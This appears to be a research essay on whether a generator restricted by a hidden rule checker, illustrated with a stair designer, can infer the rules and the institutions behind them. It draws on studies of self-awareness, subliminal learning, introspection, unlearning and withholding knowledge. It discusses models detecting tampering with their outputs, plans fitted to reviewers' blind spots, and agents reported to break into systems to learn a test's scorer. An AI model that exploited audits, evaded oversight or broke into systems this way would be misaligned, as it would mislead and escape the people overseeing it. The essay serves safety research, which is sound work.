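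Most of these tasks also gave the model help that a stair designer wouldn't get. They attached a name to each hidden fact, and the prompt in the city task explained that a company encodes real cities as ID numbers. Nothing in a set of masked stairs marks the missing 240 mm risers as something to explain. The task with two unnamed functions is closest to the stair designer's situation, and it was one of the tasks on which the model performed poorly.

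The results still make it plausible that a designer built on a language model could answer "risers stay under about 220 mm", provided it chose from finely spaced heights rather than only four. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. Both models are now old, and stronger ones might do better.

### Describing a habit

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to choose between two options according to a pattern, such as always taking the riskier one, but did not train them to describe themselves. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the models could in some circumstances then report the pattern, with answers like "I am risky".

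This experiment is closer to the stair designer's situation than the one with unnamed cities, because the designer also trains on examples of its own kind of choice. Based on the result, the designer should give an answer such as "I choose low risers". But that answer describes a habit, which could come from clients' tastes instead of a cap.

Such self-descriptions take very little training to produce. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. An add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough. The paper also found that the internal representations behind the self-descriptions were specific to one domain, so a designer that could describe its risers might be unable to describe its handrails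 accurately.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) extended this work to a stronger model, GPT-4.1, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned it first on data known to make models behave harmfully in general, then on data known to reverse the effect. Without seeing any examples of their own behavior, the harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model and the repaired versions rated themselves.

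*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more skeptical and argues that what language models say about themselves is generic. Training models to predict one of their own biases, a tendency to agree, made their predictions far better. But the training also changed the bias, so a model could give the answer it was trained to give and be wrong about its current behavior. A tester should therefore compare a stair designer's answer with the stairs it now produces when the checker is off. If it answers "I never use 240 mm" but uses 240 mm in 5% of unmasked stairs, its answer describes its training data rather than its current behavior.

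### Working out who made the rule

To get from "I avoid tall risers" to "a building authority forbids tall risers", a designer would need to know that such authorities limit riser heights, and then recognize that such a limit could explain its own stairs. Philosophers call this step abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested a similar inference with three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no samples of its replies. They then put sample replies in the prompt as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

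GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, but it had already used that name 49% of the time with no samples. It couldn't reliably identify the other two chatbots, and after vowel-heavy replies it was less likely to answer "Axolotl" than before. GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify any of the three.

A second test used the samples for training instead of putting them in the prompt. GPT-4o was fine-tuned over seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. It called itself Axolotl more often than at the start in each of the first five rounds, but less often in the last two. Imran and colleagues suggest that it may have been forgetting the descriptions as fine-tuning continued.

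The descriptions also made the habit easier to learn. After four rounds, half the words in GPT-4o's replies began with vowels, while a copy that hadn't been trained on descriptions of Axolotl needed all seven rounds to reach that level. If the same holds for stair design, a designer trained on descriptions of riser limits would learn a hidden cap sooner than one that wasn't.

This experiment offers the most direct support of any here for a designer that answers "a building authority forbids this", but the support is thin. It worked in one model, and mostly for a behavior as conspicuous as switching to German, whereas a missing riser height is easy to overlook. It also worked only because the researchers had supplied the facts about the chatbots beforehand. A designer that had never encountered building control would have no such explanation available, while one built from an ordinary language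 model would have plenty, and the masked stairs would only have to prompt it to use them.

### Legal moves without a coherent map

Some generators obey a rule almost perfectly without learning anything that a simple statement could sum up. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used taxi rides in Manhattan to generate routes, wrote each route as a series of compass directions, and trained networks from scratch to predict the next direction. The hidden rule was the street map, because a turn is legal only where there is a street. Nearly 100% of the networks' top predictions were legal. A probe of their internal activity also identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

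Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the predictions were consistent. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination have the same legal routes ahead of them, however they got there, but the networks' predictions for them often differed. On a scale where the true map scores 1, a network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for consistency and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, some streets ran in physically impossible directions and others would have had to pass above neighboring streets.

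A test with detours showed why this matters. At each step, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let it continue. The table gives the share of complete routes that were legal.

| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of steps | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with random variation | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
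| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The networks in the last two rows were the same size, so size doesn't explain the gap between them. The one trained on random walks had about three times as many routes to learn from, but their variety is a more likely explanation, since a random walk reaches places that an efficient driver would never go. By the same logic, a stair designer that used the whole range of permitted heights would give itself better data for learning a rule than one that mostly used a few of them.

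Vafa and colleagues were responding partly to research on the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict moves from game transcripts and found that probes could recover the position of the pieces, which suggested that the networks had built an internal model of the board. Vafa and colleagues retested two of those networks. The one trained on artificially generated games did well on the consistency tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately when forced into unusual moves. Both networks had scored about the same on the older tests. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a network's internal model is sound, and cites a 2024 analysis that found the Othello network's model to be fragmented.

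How far this applies to stairs depends on the rule. The 220 mm cap applies to each riser separately, so a designer that proposes every height up to the cap and none above it has learned the whole rule. The requirement that risers add up to the height between two floors is more like the street map. Ten risers of 180 mm and nine of 200 mm both climb 1,800 mm and leave the same height to go, so a designer that treats the two flights differently hasn't learned the requirement. Its proposals could still look right, because almost any riser is fine until the last few.

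The taxi and Othello networks couldn't answer questions in words, so the experiments on them don't directly test whether a model can state a rule. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 for consistency when two partial sets of clues left the same arrangements open. So when rules depend on a long history, even a designer with an excellent record might be unable to correctly state the rules it was obeying.

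### When a language model makes the repairs

A plain program that holds the rules can teach a designer only what its masks contain. Builders might instead use a second language model that has read the regulations. It would repair the designer's illegal stairs, and the builders would fine-tune the designer on the repairs. The designer could learn more than the rules from those repairs, through an effect called subliminal learning.

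Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by instructing a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as the owl, and then having it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to favor the same animal, although its training data never mentioned animals.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with number lists, this worked only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the theory behind this condition. If both models start with the same weights, imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's. Imitation does not have this effect on a student that starts with different weights.

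Transfer now seems to depend strongly, but not entirely, on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Tang and colleagues trained many small models on number lists and counted the students whose preference ended up stronger than every control's. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students met this test, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two unrelated families of models, OLMo and Qwen.

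Skills as well as tastes can pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. After training on the answers, a student with the same base model counted letters better. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, practically the same as its control's 9.3%.

None of this applies to a mask. A program that strikes out 240 mm produces the same list whatever else its programmers know about building inspectors, and it shares no weights with the designer. When the designer trains on its own masked outputs, it is in effect its own teacher and has no hidden trait to pass on. A repairing model is different because it must choose among many legal stairs, and its choices could carry traces of everything else it has learned. The obvious way to build one, teaching the regulations to a copy of the designer, is also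 the riskiest. The experiments so far have transferred preferences and skills, so it's only a guess that knowledge of institutions could be transferred the same way.

Using an unrelated model for the repairs would probably help, though the protection would be weaker if it returned explanations as well as dimensions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes a version of the experiment in which the teacher answers ordinary questions in prose. Preferences then passed even between different models, although a filter had removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject. Later investigation found faint traces that human readers could often spot.

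Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, vanished when they trained all of a model's weights, and depended heavily on the prompt. One student whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 13% without it. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

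Feng and colleagues dispute the finding about rank. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell almost steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Penalties that kept the weights close to their original values also strengthened the effect. Builders who limit changes to a designer's weights to protect it could therefore make this kind of leakage worse.

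## Experiments: a generator shown its own constrained history

Leakage through context can happen without training. A language model's context is all the text it reads before making a choice, up to a limit called its context window. A stair designer's context might contain the client's brief, the flights it has finished, the checker's rejection notices, and error messages explaining the rejections. The finished flights may include heights that the designer would almost never have chosen on its own.

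Nobody appears to have shown a generator its own masked outputs, removed the mask and counted how often it broke the hidden rule. But researchers have tested whether language models can infer rules from examples in a prompt, and whether the models notice words that someone else put into their replies.

### A choice the designer would not have made

The devoted designer gives 240 mm a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three heights 0.01. At the first flight, the checker removes 240 mm, the draw gives 180 mm, and the program adds "180 mm" to the context. From then on, the designer's context presents 180 mm as its own choice and doesn't mention a checker.

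The surprisal of a choice is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the generator gave it before the draw. For the 180 mm riser this is 6.6 bits. The devoted designer's unmasked choices average 0.24 bits, because it nearly always chooses 240 mm, so the masked riser is about 27 times as surprising as its usual output. If its preferences stayed the same, an unmasked designer would choose a height other than 240 mm on two flights in a row less than once in a thousand jobs.

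For the indifferent designer, every height has a surprisal of 2 bits with or without the mask, so no single riser looks odd. The only clue would be a long run of risers with none at 240 mm.

A designer built on a language model could in principle detect the mismatch. It computes its probabilities just before the draw, and later steps can still use the internal activity from that computation. Restarting the program wouldn't prevent this if the same text were reloaded, because the network would repeat the same computation.

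A software fault or a person editing the file could cause the same mismatch, so detecting it doesn't reveal the rule. The designer might copy the pattern and choose 180 mm again, or go back to 240 mm at the next flight. It might also infer that something is interfering with its output, which would bring it closer to discovering the checker.

In practice, a model can strongly prefer a forbidden option. Zhang and colleagues asked a leading language model to write code in TileLang, a specialist programming language. In every sample, it wrote T.Buffer, a name from a related language, instead of T.Tensor, the name TileLang expects. If a mask had allowed only T.Tensor, the model would have kept reading code that it would not have written on its own.

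### Inferring a rule from examples in the prompt

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether neural networks could infer an unfamiliar rule from legal examples alone. The researchers generated random artificial languages, each defined by a small machine with 4 to 12 states. In each state, only one to four symbols could come next. A prompt contained 10 to 20 legal strings from one language, each up to 50 symbols long, and the network had to predict every next symbol. The researchers trained the networks on many such languages and tested them on new ones.

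Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, did best. Most other types did worse than a simple program that counts which symbols follow which, unless they had a very large amount of training. The accuracy score was lenient because it checked only whether the network's top prediction was legal, so a stair designer that always favored 180 mm would get a perfect score.

The transformers also seem to have relied largely on a kind of counting. Akyürek and colleagues found components that located earlier places where the last two symbols had appeared together and identified what came next. They also compared the networks' predictions with those of other methods using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that don't overlap.

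| Compared with a large transformer's predictions | Distance |
|---|---|
| Counts of what followed the last two symbols, combined by a small trained network | 0.16 |
| Plain counts of what followed the last two symbols | 0.21 |
| A standard algorithm that tries to reconstruct the hidden machine | 0.31 |
| The true language | 0.36 |

This comparison covered only the first 100 symbols of each prompt, when the network had few examples to work from, so some distance from the true language was unavoidable. It still suggests that the network was matching local patterns more than reconstructing the rule. A stair designer working this way could look up its earlier 220 mm risers and choose a going that had followed one of them. It would respect the pitch limit for that riser without having learned the limit, but it would have nothing to look up for a riser height it had never used.

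The main comparison varied the number of practice problems from 150 to 40,000 but kept the prompts at 10 to 20 strings, so it doesn't show how accuracy improves with each extra example. Simple counting gives a rough estimate for a stair designer. If the designer starts with one imaginary observation of each height and adds one for every riser it reads, the probability of 240 mm falls from 25% to about 7% after ten masked risers and to about 2% after forty.

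Suppose the devoted designer's preference is equivalent to 100 earlier observations, 97 of them of 240 mm. After forty masked risers it would still give that height a probability of 69%, and it would need 870 to get down to 10%. A strong preference would have the opposite effect on a designer that considered the possibility of a ban, because each missing 240 mm riser would be stronger evidence of one. The context route might therefore leak very little to a designer that only counts and a great deal to one that looks for an explanation.

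These networks also had the advantage of practice at inferring languages from prompts. A designer trained only on stairs would have had less reason to develop that skill. However, researchers have found simpler versions of the same pattern-matching components in ordinary language models, and Akyürek and colleagues improved models of ordinary text by building such components into them. A restricted designer that uses a language model would probably start with some of this ability.

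An experiment on leakage could borrow its setup from *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses six artificial languages and supplies the same strings either as training data or as examples in a prompt. Researchers could replace the strings with masked stairs and directly compare leakage through training with leakage through the prompt.

### Asking a model whether it meant what it wrote

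Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own words from inserted ones. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced it to answer with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say the word, and it typically said it had been an accident.

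A model could reach that answer just by seeing that "bread" doesn't fit the sentence. To test whether it also checked what it had been planning to say, Lindsey added a pattern associated with bread to the model's internal activity from when it was reading the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 then became more likely to accept "bread" as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect. Lindsey concluded that the model relied partly on its earlier activity to decide whether a word was its own.

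Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words. The paper's success rate of about 20% comes from a different experiment, in which the model had to notice and name a concept that he had added to its internal activity. Opus 4 and 4.1 reached that rate under the best settings, and they never reported a concept when he hadn't added one. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 answers suggested that it had recognized the concept.

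Lindsey warns that these abilities are highly unreliable and usually fail. He used only a few prompts, the alterations are unlike anything a model meets in ordinary use, and the mechanisms may be narrow and shallow. Models also added details about their experiences that he couldn't verify. The questioning also matters for a stair designer, because Lindsey asked his models about a specific, random word, whereas a masked designer reads a plausible riser height and nobody asks it anything.

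G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, examined how a model might notice inserted text. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They then started its answer with "Haggis is". They chose five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, and in these the model gave the correct verdict a probability of between 56% and 99%. Because of this selection, the figures don't show how often detection works in general.

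G. and Lindsey then replaced the model's stored internal activity for the question with its activity from a request to describe haggis. The probability of the correct verdict fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. The model had apparently compared its answer with a stored plan, and the replacement made the two match. The devoted stair designer has a similar plan, since it is almost certain of 240 mm before it writes anything.

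The same model also became less certain in its next predictions after an unusually surprising word, without reporting the word. G. and Lindsey could produce this effect by altering the internal features that tracked surprise. Those features played no part in the model's explicit reports, so its reactions and its reports rely on different mechanisms.

This reaction could distort a test of compliance without the mask. Suppose reading a surprising 180 mm riser makes the devoted designer less certain, so its probability of choosing 240 mm drops from 97% to 85%. Its compliance would rise from 3% to 15% even though it had learned nothing about the cap. Researchers could check for this by inserting equally surprising choices that don't follow any rule.

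### Changing words while a model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested an intervention that, like a mask, acts while the generator is writing. He asked 19 open models simple factual questions, and a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". The models had to continue from the altered text. He tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and word, and three of the 19 models judged all the replies by majority vote.

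| Reaction | Share of judged replies, by model |
|---|---|
| Became incoherent or fixated on the odd word | 62% to 97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12% to 48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1% to 46% |
| Stated that a word had been replaced | 0% to 1.3% |

Across all the models, fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been replaced. Replies that commented on the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke by the model or a mistake in the user's question. In one reply, the model corrected "Canoeberra" to "Canberra" without explaining how the error had happened.

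For all 19 models, average surprisal over the next eight tokens was higher than in an unaltered answer. Cetoli takes this as a sign that every model registered the swap internally. The increase is weak evidence that the models recognized interference with their own output, because a nonsensical word makes any text harder to continue, whoever wrote it. The low rate of explicit reports may understate what the models could have explained, because the program kept replacing "the" while they tried to comment. One model that tried to describe the problem wrote that "lantern is replaced with lantern".

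A mask disrupts the text much less. It selects from options to which the generator gave some probability, so the text usually remains sensible. If models can rarely explain the sudden appearance of "scarf", a generator designing stairs is unlikely to report that 240 mm has been removed from its options. Leakage is still possible, because the generator could adapt to the missing height without mentioning it.

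### Going back to the preferred answer

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice inserted text that opposes their stable preferences. They kept only preferences that a model expressed consistently across seven phrasings of a question, such as one for independent games over blockbusters. They then inserted an argument for the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation, and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from somewhere else. This setup is closer to a designer that favors 240 mm but reads that it chose 180.

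Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never raised a false alarm on unaltered text. Detection depended heavily on the question, and with the best prompting the model caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

The model also often returned to its original preference without reporting an insertion. This happened in 28% of cases when the inserted text was in an earlier turn and 25% when it was in the reasoning. How often the model returned to its preference depended strongly on whether the inserted text opposed that preference. Differences in writing style mainly affected whether the model reported the text as foreign.

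Masked stairs would contain few stylistic clues, because the designer writes everything except the choices the mask changes. The results therefore suggest that the designer would return to 240 mm more often than it would report any interference. The checker would block each attempt, and the designer would be no more compliant than before. A strong preference would then protect against leakage through context, at least as measured by compliance.

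Wang and colleagues also replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked models to continue. Of 14 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the replacement without being asked, and they did so rarely. Some of the apparent detection in other tests came from accidental clues. In one case, software had left hidden formatting tags in the altered messages, and detection rates changed after the researchers removed them. A checker that leaves a tag, an odd space or a different number format beside each masked choice could reveal its presence in the same way.

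Other text in the context can matter even more. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's internal activity for earlier text. The model's answers normally denied any change, although its internal signals showed that it had detected one. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A designer given a description of masked generation might similarly become better at recognizing that its own outputs were masked.

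### Removed knowledge that comes back

So far the designer has had to infer the rule from its own choices. The rule can also appear in its context, which gives the designer access to it even if the builders carefully kept regulations out of its training.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, is not enough to prevent the model from using that knowledge. A language model can learn from its prompt, so anyone who supplies the missing knowledge there can make the model behave as though it had never forgotten it. They call this ununlearning, and it applies even to exact unlearning, which aims to leave a model as if it had never seen the deleted data. They conclude that developers also need to filter content while the model is running.

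The argument also applies to a designer whose builders filtered its training data, because exact unlearning tries to put a model in that same position. Shumailov and colleagues are concerned with knowledge that gets back in through the prompt, and a restricted designer's own checker could put it there. An error message such as "Riser exceeds 220 mm, see Approved Document K" gives the designer the exact cap, which it could not learn from any number of stairs chosen from the four-height menu. The message also indicates that there are published documents about stairs and that designs have to follow them.

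How much the designer could do with this would depend on what else it had been trained on. A model trained on many texts about governments could connect the message to inspectors, penalties and appeals, while one trained only on geometry and materials might treat "Approved Document K" as a meaningless label attached to a number. In the second case, the builders would still have lost control over the number, but they might have kept most of the institutional knowledge out of the model.

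### Keeping the knowledge in the decoder

Some methods keep a record of past encounters with the rules but don't feed it to the generator. One example is ASAp, an algorithm that Park and colleagues published in 2024. Its decoder, the program that draws each choice from the generator's probabilities, records where past samples hit dead ends and uses that record to correct the distortion that masks cause.

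The example of "a" and "ba" shows how such a record can help. Ordinary masking starts 40% of outputs with "b", but if the generator ran freely, only about 6% of its legal outputs would start that way. Alpay and Senturk explain that an exact correction must weight each option by the probability that the generator would go on to finish legally. These probabilities aren't available in advance, so the decoder initially sets them all to 1.

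Suppose the first sample is "ba". The generator gave only a 1% probability to the one legal continuation after "b", so the decoder lowers the weight of "b" from 0.4 to 0.004. The weight of "a" is still 0.6, so "b" is temporarily too rare. When the decoder later draws "a", it lowers that weight from 0.6 to 0.06, because the generator would have stopped there only 10% of the time. The probability of starting with "b" is now 0.004 out of 0.064, or 6.25%, which is correct.

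The record contains a good deal of information about the rule, but the generator's weights haven't changed and the record isn't in its context. The correction also brings the finished outputs closer to the generator's unmasked behavior. In this example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two falls from about 4.7 bits to 4.0, the lowest possible for any method that produces only legal outputs. A designer reading a corrected history would therefore have somewhat less to notice, though the forbidden options would still be missing.

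This protection depends on keeping the record away from the designer. If engineers include the record in the prompt to steer the designer away from dead ends, they also give it a list of the places where its preferences conflict with the rules.

### What to leave in the context

Builders can choose how much of the designer's history to put back into its context, and each addition gives the designer another way to learn the rules.

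| What the designer reads | What it could learn | What it would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each task | Patterns in the choices it has made so far in this task | Patterns that appear only across many tasks |
| History without rejections | Which options never appear, and which past choices were surprising | The exact cap and the reason for it |
| Full logs with error messages | Which proposals failed, plus any limits, reasons and authorities that the messages name | Whatever the messages leave out |

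A fresh context offers less protection when tasks are long. If a task is a single staircase, the context contains only a few of the designer's choices, but a forty-flight building gives the designer many more chances to detect a missing height. Builders could clear the context after every flight and pass on only what the next one needs, such as the remaining height and the available floor space, but this might make it harder to keep the flights consistent. They would also have to remove any notes the designer saves for itself, because those could carry the same patterns into the next session.

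The second option requires care if the checker rejects proposals and asks for another draw. The devoted designer would have an average of 32 proposals rejected before each legal riser, and the indifferent one would have about 13 rejected over forty flights. Unless the program deletes these attempts before the designer continues, the designer has direct evidence that 240 mm fails and no longer has to infer this from its absence.

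Full logs are the most convenient for engineers, because a designer that reads why a proposal failed can correct it sooner. Builders could get part of this benefit by telling the designer only that a proposal failed, without giving a limit or a source. They could also keep the detailed messages in a separate log for human engineers.

If someone trained on the saved transcripts, what the designer learns from its context could become permanent, because the transcripts contain the rejected proposals and error messages. Builders who train on past jobs would therefore need to remove the checker's messages first, even if they considered them harmless during the job.

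## Does leakage defeat the purpose of a restricted designer?

Leakage can defeat the purpose within a few dozen stairs if builders want their designer never to learn a riser limit. Masked stairs alone reveal very little about inspectors, penalties and appeals, so leakage is less of a problem if builders want to keep the designer ignorant of those. The risk is higher when the designer already has the knowledge in a suppressed form, because a small hint may then bring back far more than it contains.

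### The case for withholding knowledge

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a powerful AI system that plans mass transit for a new city. The builders first run it on made-up cities, where its plans look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. If the system has a model of the reviewers, its plans may fit the reviewers' judgment better than the city's needs. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. The student's scores go up but become a steadily worse measure of what the student knows.

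A system without a model of people doesn't escape this problem entirely. When reviewers find a flaw, they reject the plan, try to fix the system and run it again. Over many rounds, this favors versions whose flaws the reviewers overlook, so the system picks up information about the reviewers from their feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, because that system would adjust to human judgment far more often than reviewers could reject its plans.

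*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a similar idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Without detailed models of human behavior, the AI should be much less able to trick people.

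Hubinger also sees problems with the idea. He expects the best systems of this kind would, in the limit, have goals that conflict with people's, unless training prevented it. A model that reasons only about technical problems could also build another model that reasons about everything else. And because the safety of STEM AI depends on its not modeling people, it couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, although its inventions might make those systems easier to build.

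Kumar and Garrabrant add that modeling people may be the best way to do many jobs. They conclude that developers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. A restricted designer that slowly picks up knowledge about people would fall between the two.

Later researchers have developed practical ways to withhold knowledge, mostly to prevent misuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues) suggests that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. This resembles keeping the rules in a checker instead of the designer. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that produces two versions of a model, one with the sensitive knowledge and one without.

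One objection to withholding is that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to handle it properly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by training models without medical text and then teaching them to refuse medical questions. The filtered models learned to refuse better than an unfiltered one did.

Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text out of the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behavior. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) conjectures that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. This distinction matters more for a restricted designer, because its builders might hide the existence of a Building Safety Regulator without preventing a tendency to produce whatever gets approved.

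### Could the ignorance last at all?

Leakage matters more for some rules than for others. These invented examples for the stair designer range from a fact of physics to an explicit reference to an official.

| Rule | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| A tread must not crack under a person's weight | Removes thicknesses below 25 mm |
| The client must file drawings 30 days before work starts | Removes start dates in the next 30 days |
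| Each drawing must tell the builder to call the building inspector before covering the structure | Forces the designer to write this note |

The most pessimistic view is that any feedback from the rules reopens the channel that the builders closed, so the designer can't stay ignorant of the rules. Nobody appears to have published this argument about restricted designers, but others have published parts of it. Shumailov and colleagues argued that a model can use deleted knowledge once it appears in the prompt. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that even abstract tasks carry traces of the people who set them.

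The argument is strongest when it covers everything the builders do, as well as the training update. A useful designer has to improve, and its builders will improve it by studying work that passed the checker. Masked updates prevent training from directly changing the forbidden scores. But engineers also choose which designs to save, which version of the designer to keep and which complaints to fix. Each choice can pass on a little information, and over enough years this adds up to a lot.

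The filing deadline shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the designer would otherwise choose start dates evenly from the next 60 days. Each job under the mask doubles the odds that early dates are forbidden. If the designer initially gives such a ban a 1% probability, ten jobs raise it to about 91%. The earliest date in those ten jobs will typically be about two days after the first legal date, so the designer will also have a good idea of where the limit is.

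The inspector's note is in the first drawing, so the designer doesn't need to infer anything. It will also learn the minimum tread thickness, but it could have worked that out from mechanics, and the builders had no reason to hide it.

Less information can get through by slower routes than the pessimistic view assumes. Suppose the engineers build 16 versions of the designer every month and keep the one that reviewers like best. Each choice can convey at most 4 bits, which adds up to 48 bits a year. This is enough to specify four riser caps, each from a list of 1,024 values, but only six characters of ordinary text. A year of selection could teach the designer something about reviewers' tastes, but not how a planning appeal works.

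These calculations assume that the designer only absorbs information from its work and doesn't look for more. Some agents do seem to look for more. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### What a list of forbidden dimensions leaves out

On a more optimistic view, only the rules' numbers will leak. The designer learns to avoid certain dimensions without learning who enforces the limits, why they exist or what happens to people who ignore them. If those are the dangerous parts, the restriction still works. Nobody seems to have published a defense of this view either, but there is a good argument for it.

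The argument uses a definition from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). A model contains no information about a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, if its weights would not be predictably different if the true answer were different. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

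Now suppose that either a city council or a national agency enforces the riser cap, and let $Y$ stand for which one it is. The cap is 220 mm in both cases, so the masks are the same. If the designer's starting weights and clients don't depend on $Y$ either, then its weights after a period of masked work, $\theta'$, satisfy

$$I(\theta';Y) = 0$$

The designer could work under the mask indefinitely without learning which body enforces the cap, how large the fine is or how appeals work, as long as these details don't affect which options the checker permits.

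The tread rule fits this view fully. The filing deadline fits less well, because the properties of timber don't explain why construction has to wait. If the law counts working days, the permitted dates will also skip weekends and public holidays, and the designer will learn the calendar of the people who process the drawings. The inspector's note contradicts the view, because the words the designer has to write are institutional knowledge.

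Builders could have another program add the note after the designer finishes. A masked update, which doesn't train the designer to produce forced words, wouldn't be enough because the designer would still read the note as part of its input. Rathi and Radford considered a similar problem in filtering. They could leave medical words in the text without training the model to predict them, or replace the words with a marker so that the model never saw them. They point out that the first method might let the model form useful representations of the words from their context.

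Leaked dimensions can also do some harm even if the designer knows nothing about people. Suppose the checker has a bug and never measures the bottom step. Clients who want cheaper stairs reward designs with fewer steps, so the designer learns through trial and error to make the bottom step 300 mm high. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, the checker is an audit, and repeated selection favors designs that exploit what it misses.

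Passing the checker is not independent evidence that a stair is safe, because the mask guarantees a pass whatever the designer knows. The designer's ignorance protects a separate audit, such as a review by an experienced engineer. Knowing the riser cap would tell the designer little about what that engineer tends to overlook.

### When a limit suggests an institution

A third view is that the damage depends on how much leaks and what else the designer knows. Kumar and Garrabrant come closest to this view in print, because they expect risk to be lower the less information a system has about people. They don't discuss whether a system could infer an institution from an arbitrary limit, but the inference is easy to model.

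Suppose the stair designer assigns a 1% probability to some organization setting its limits, and 99% to ordinary causes such as the sizes in which timber is sold. It then encounters patterns that are each ten times as likely if an organization is responsible. For example, start dates might skip public holidays, or offices might have a lower riser cap than houses. If the patterns are independent, one raises the probability to about 9%, two to 50% and three to 91%. A designer without the concept of an organization can't make this inference, however many patterns it encounters.

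Even a knowledgeable designer can infer little from the tread rule, because mechanics already explains it. It could infer more if the checker required 40 mm where 25 mm would hold, since the extra 15 mm reflects somebody's caution. How much a designer can infer from the filing deadline depends mostly on its prior knowledge. A designer trained only on geometry might learn just a 30-day gap, while one built on an ordinary language model could recognize a permit process and recall what usually goes with it. The geometry-only designer might even reproduce the inspector's note as a meaningless string of symbols.

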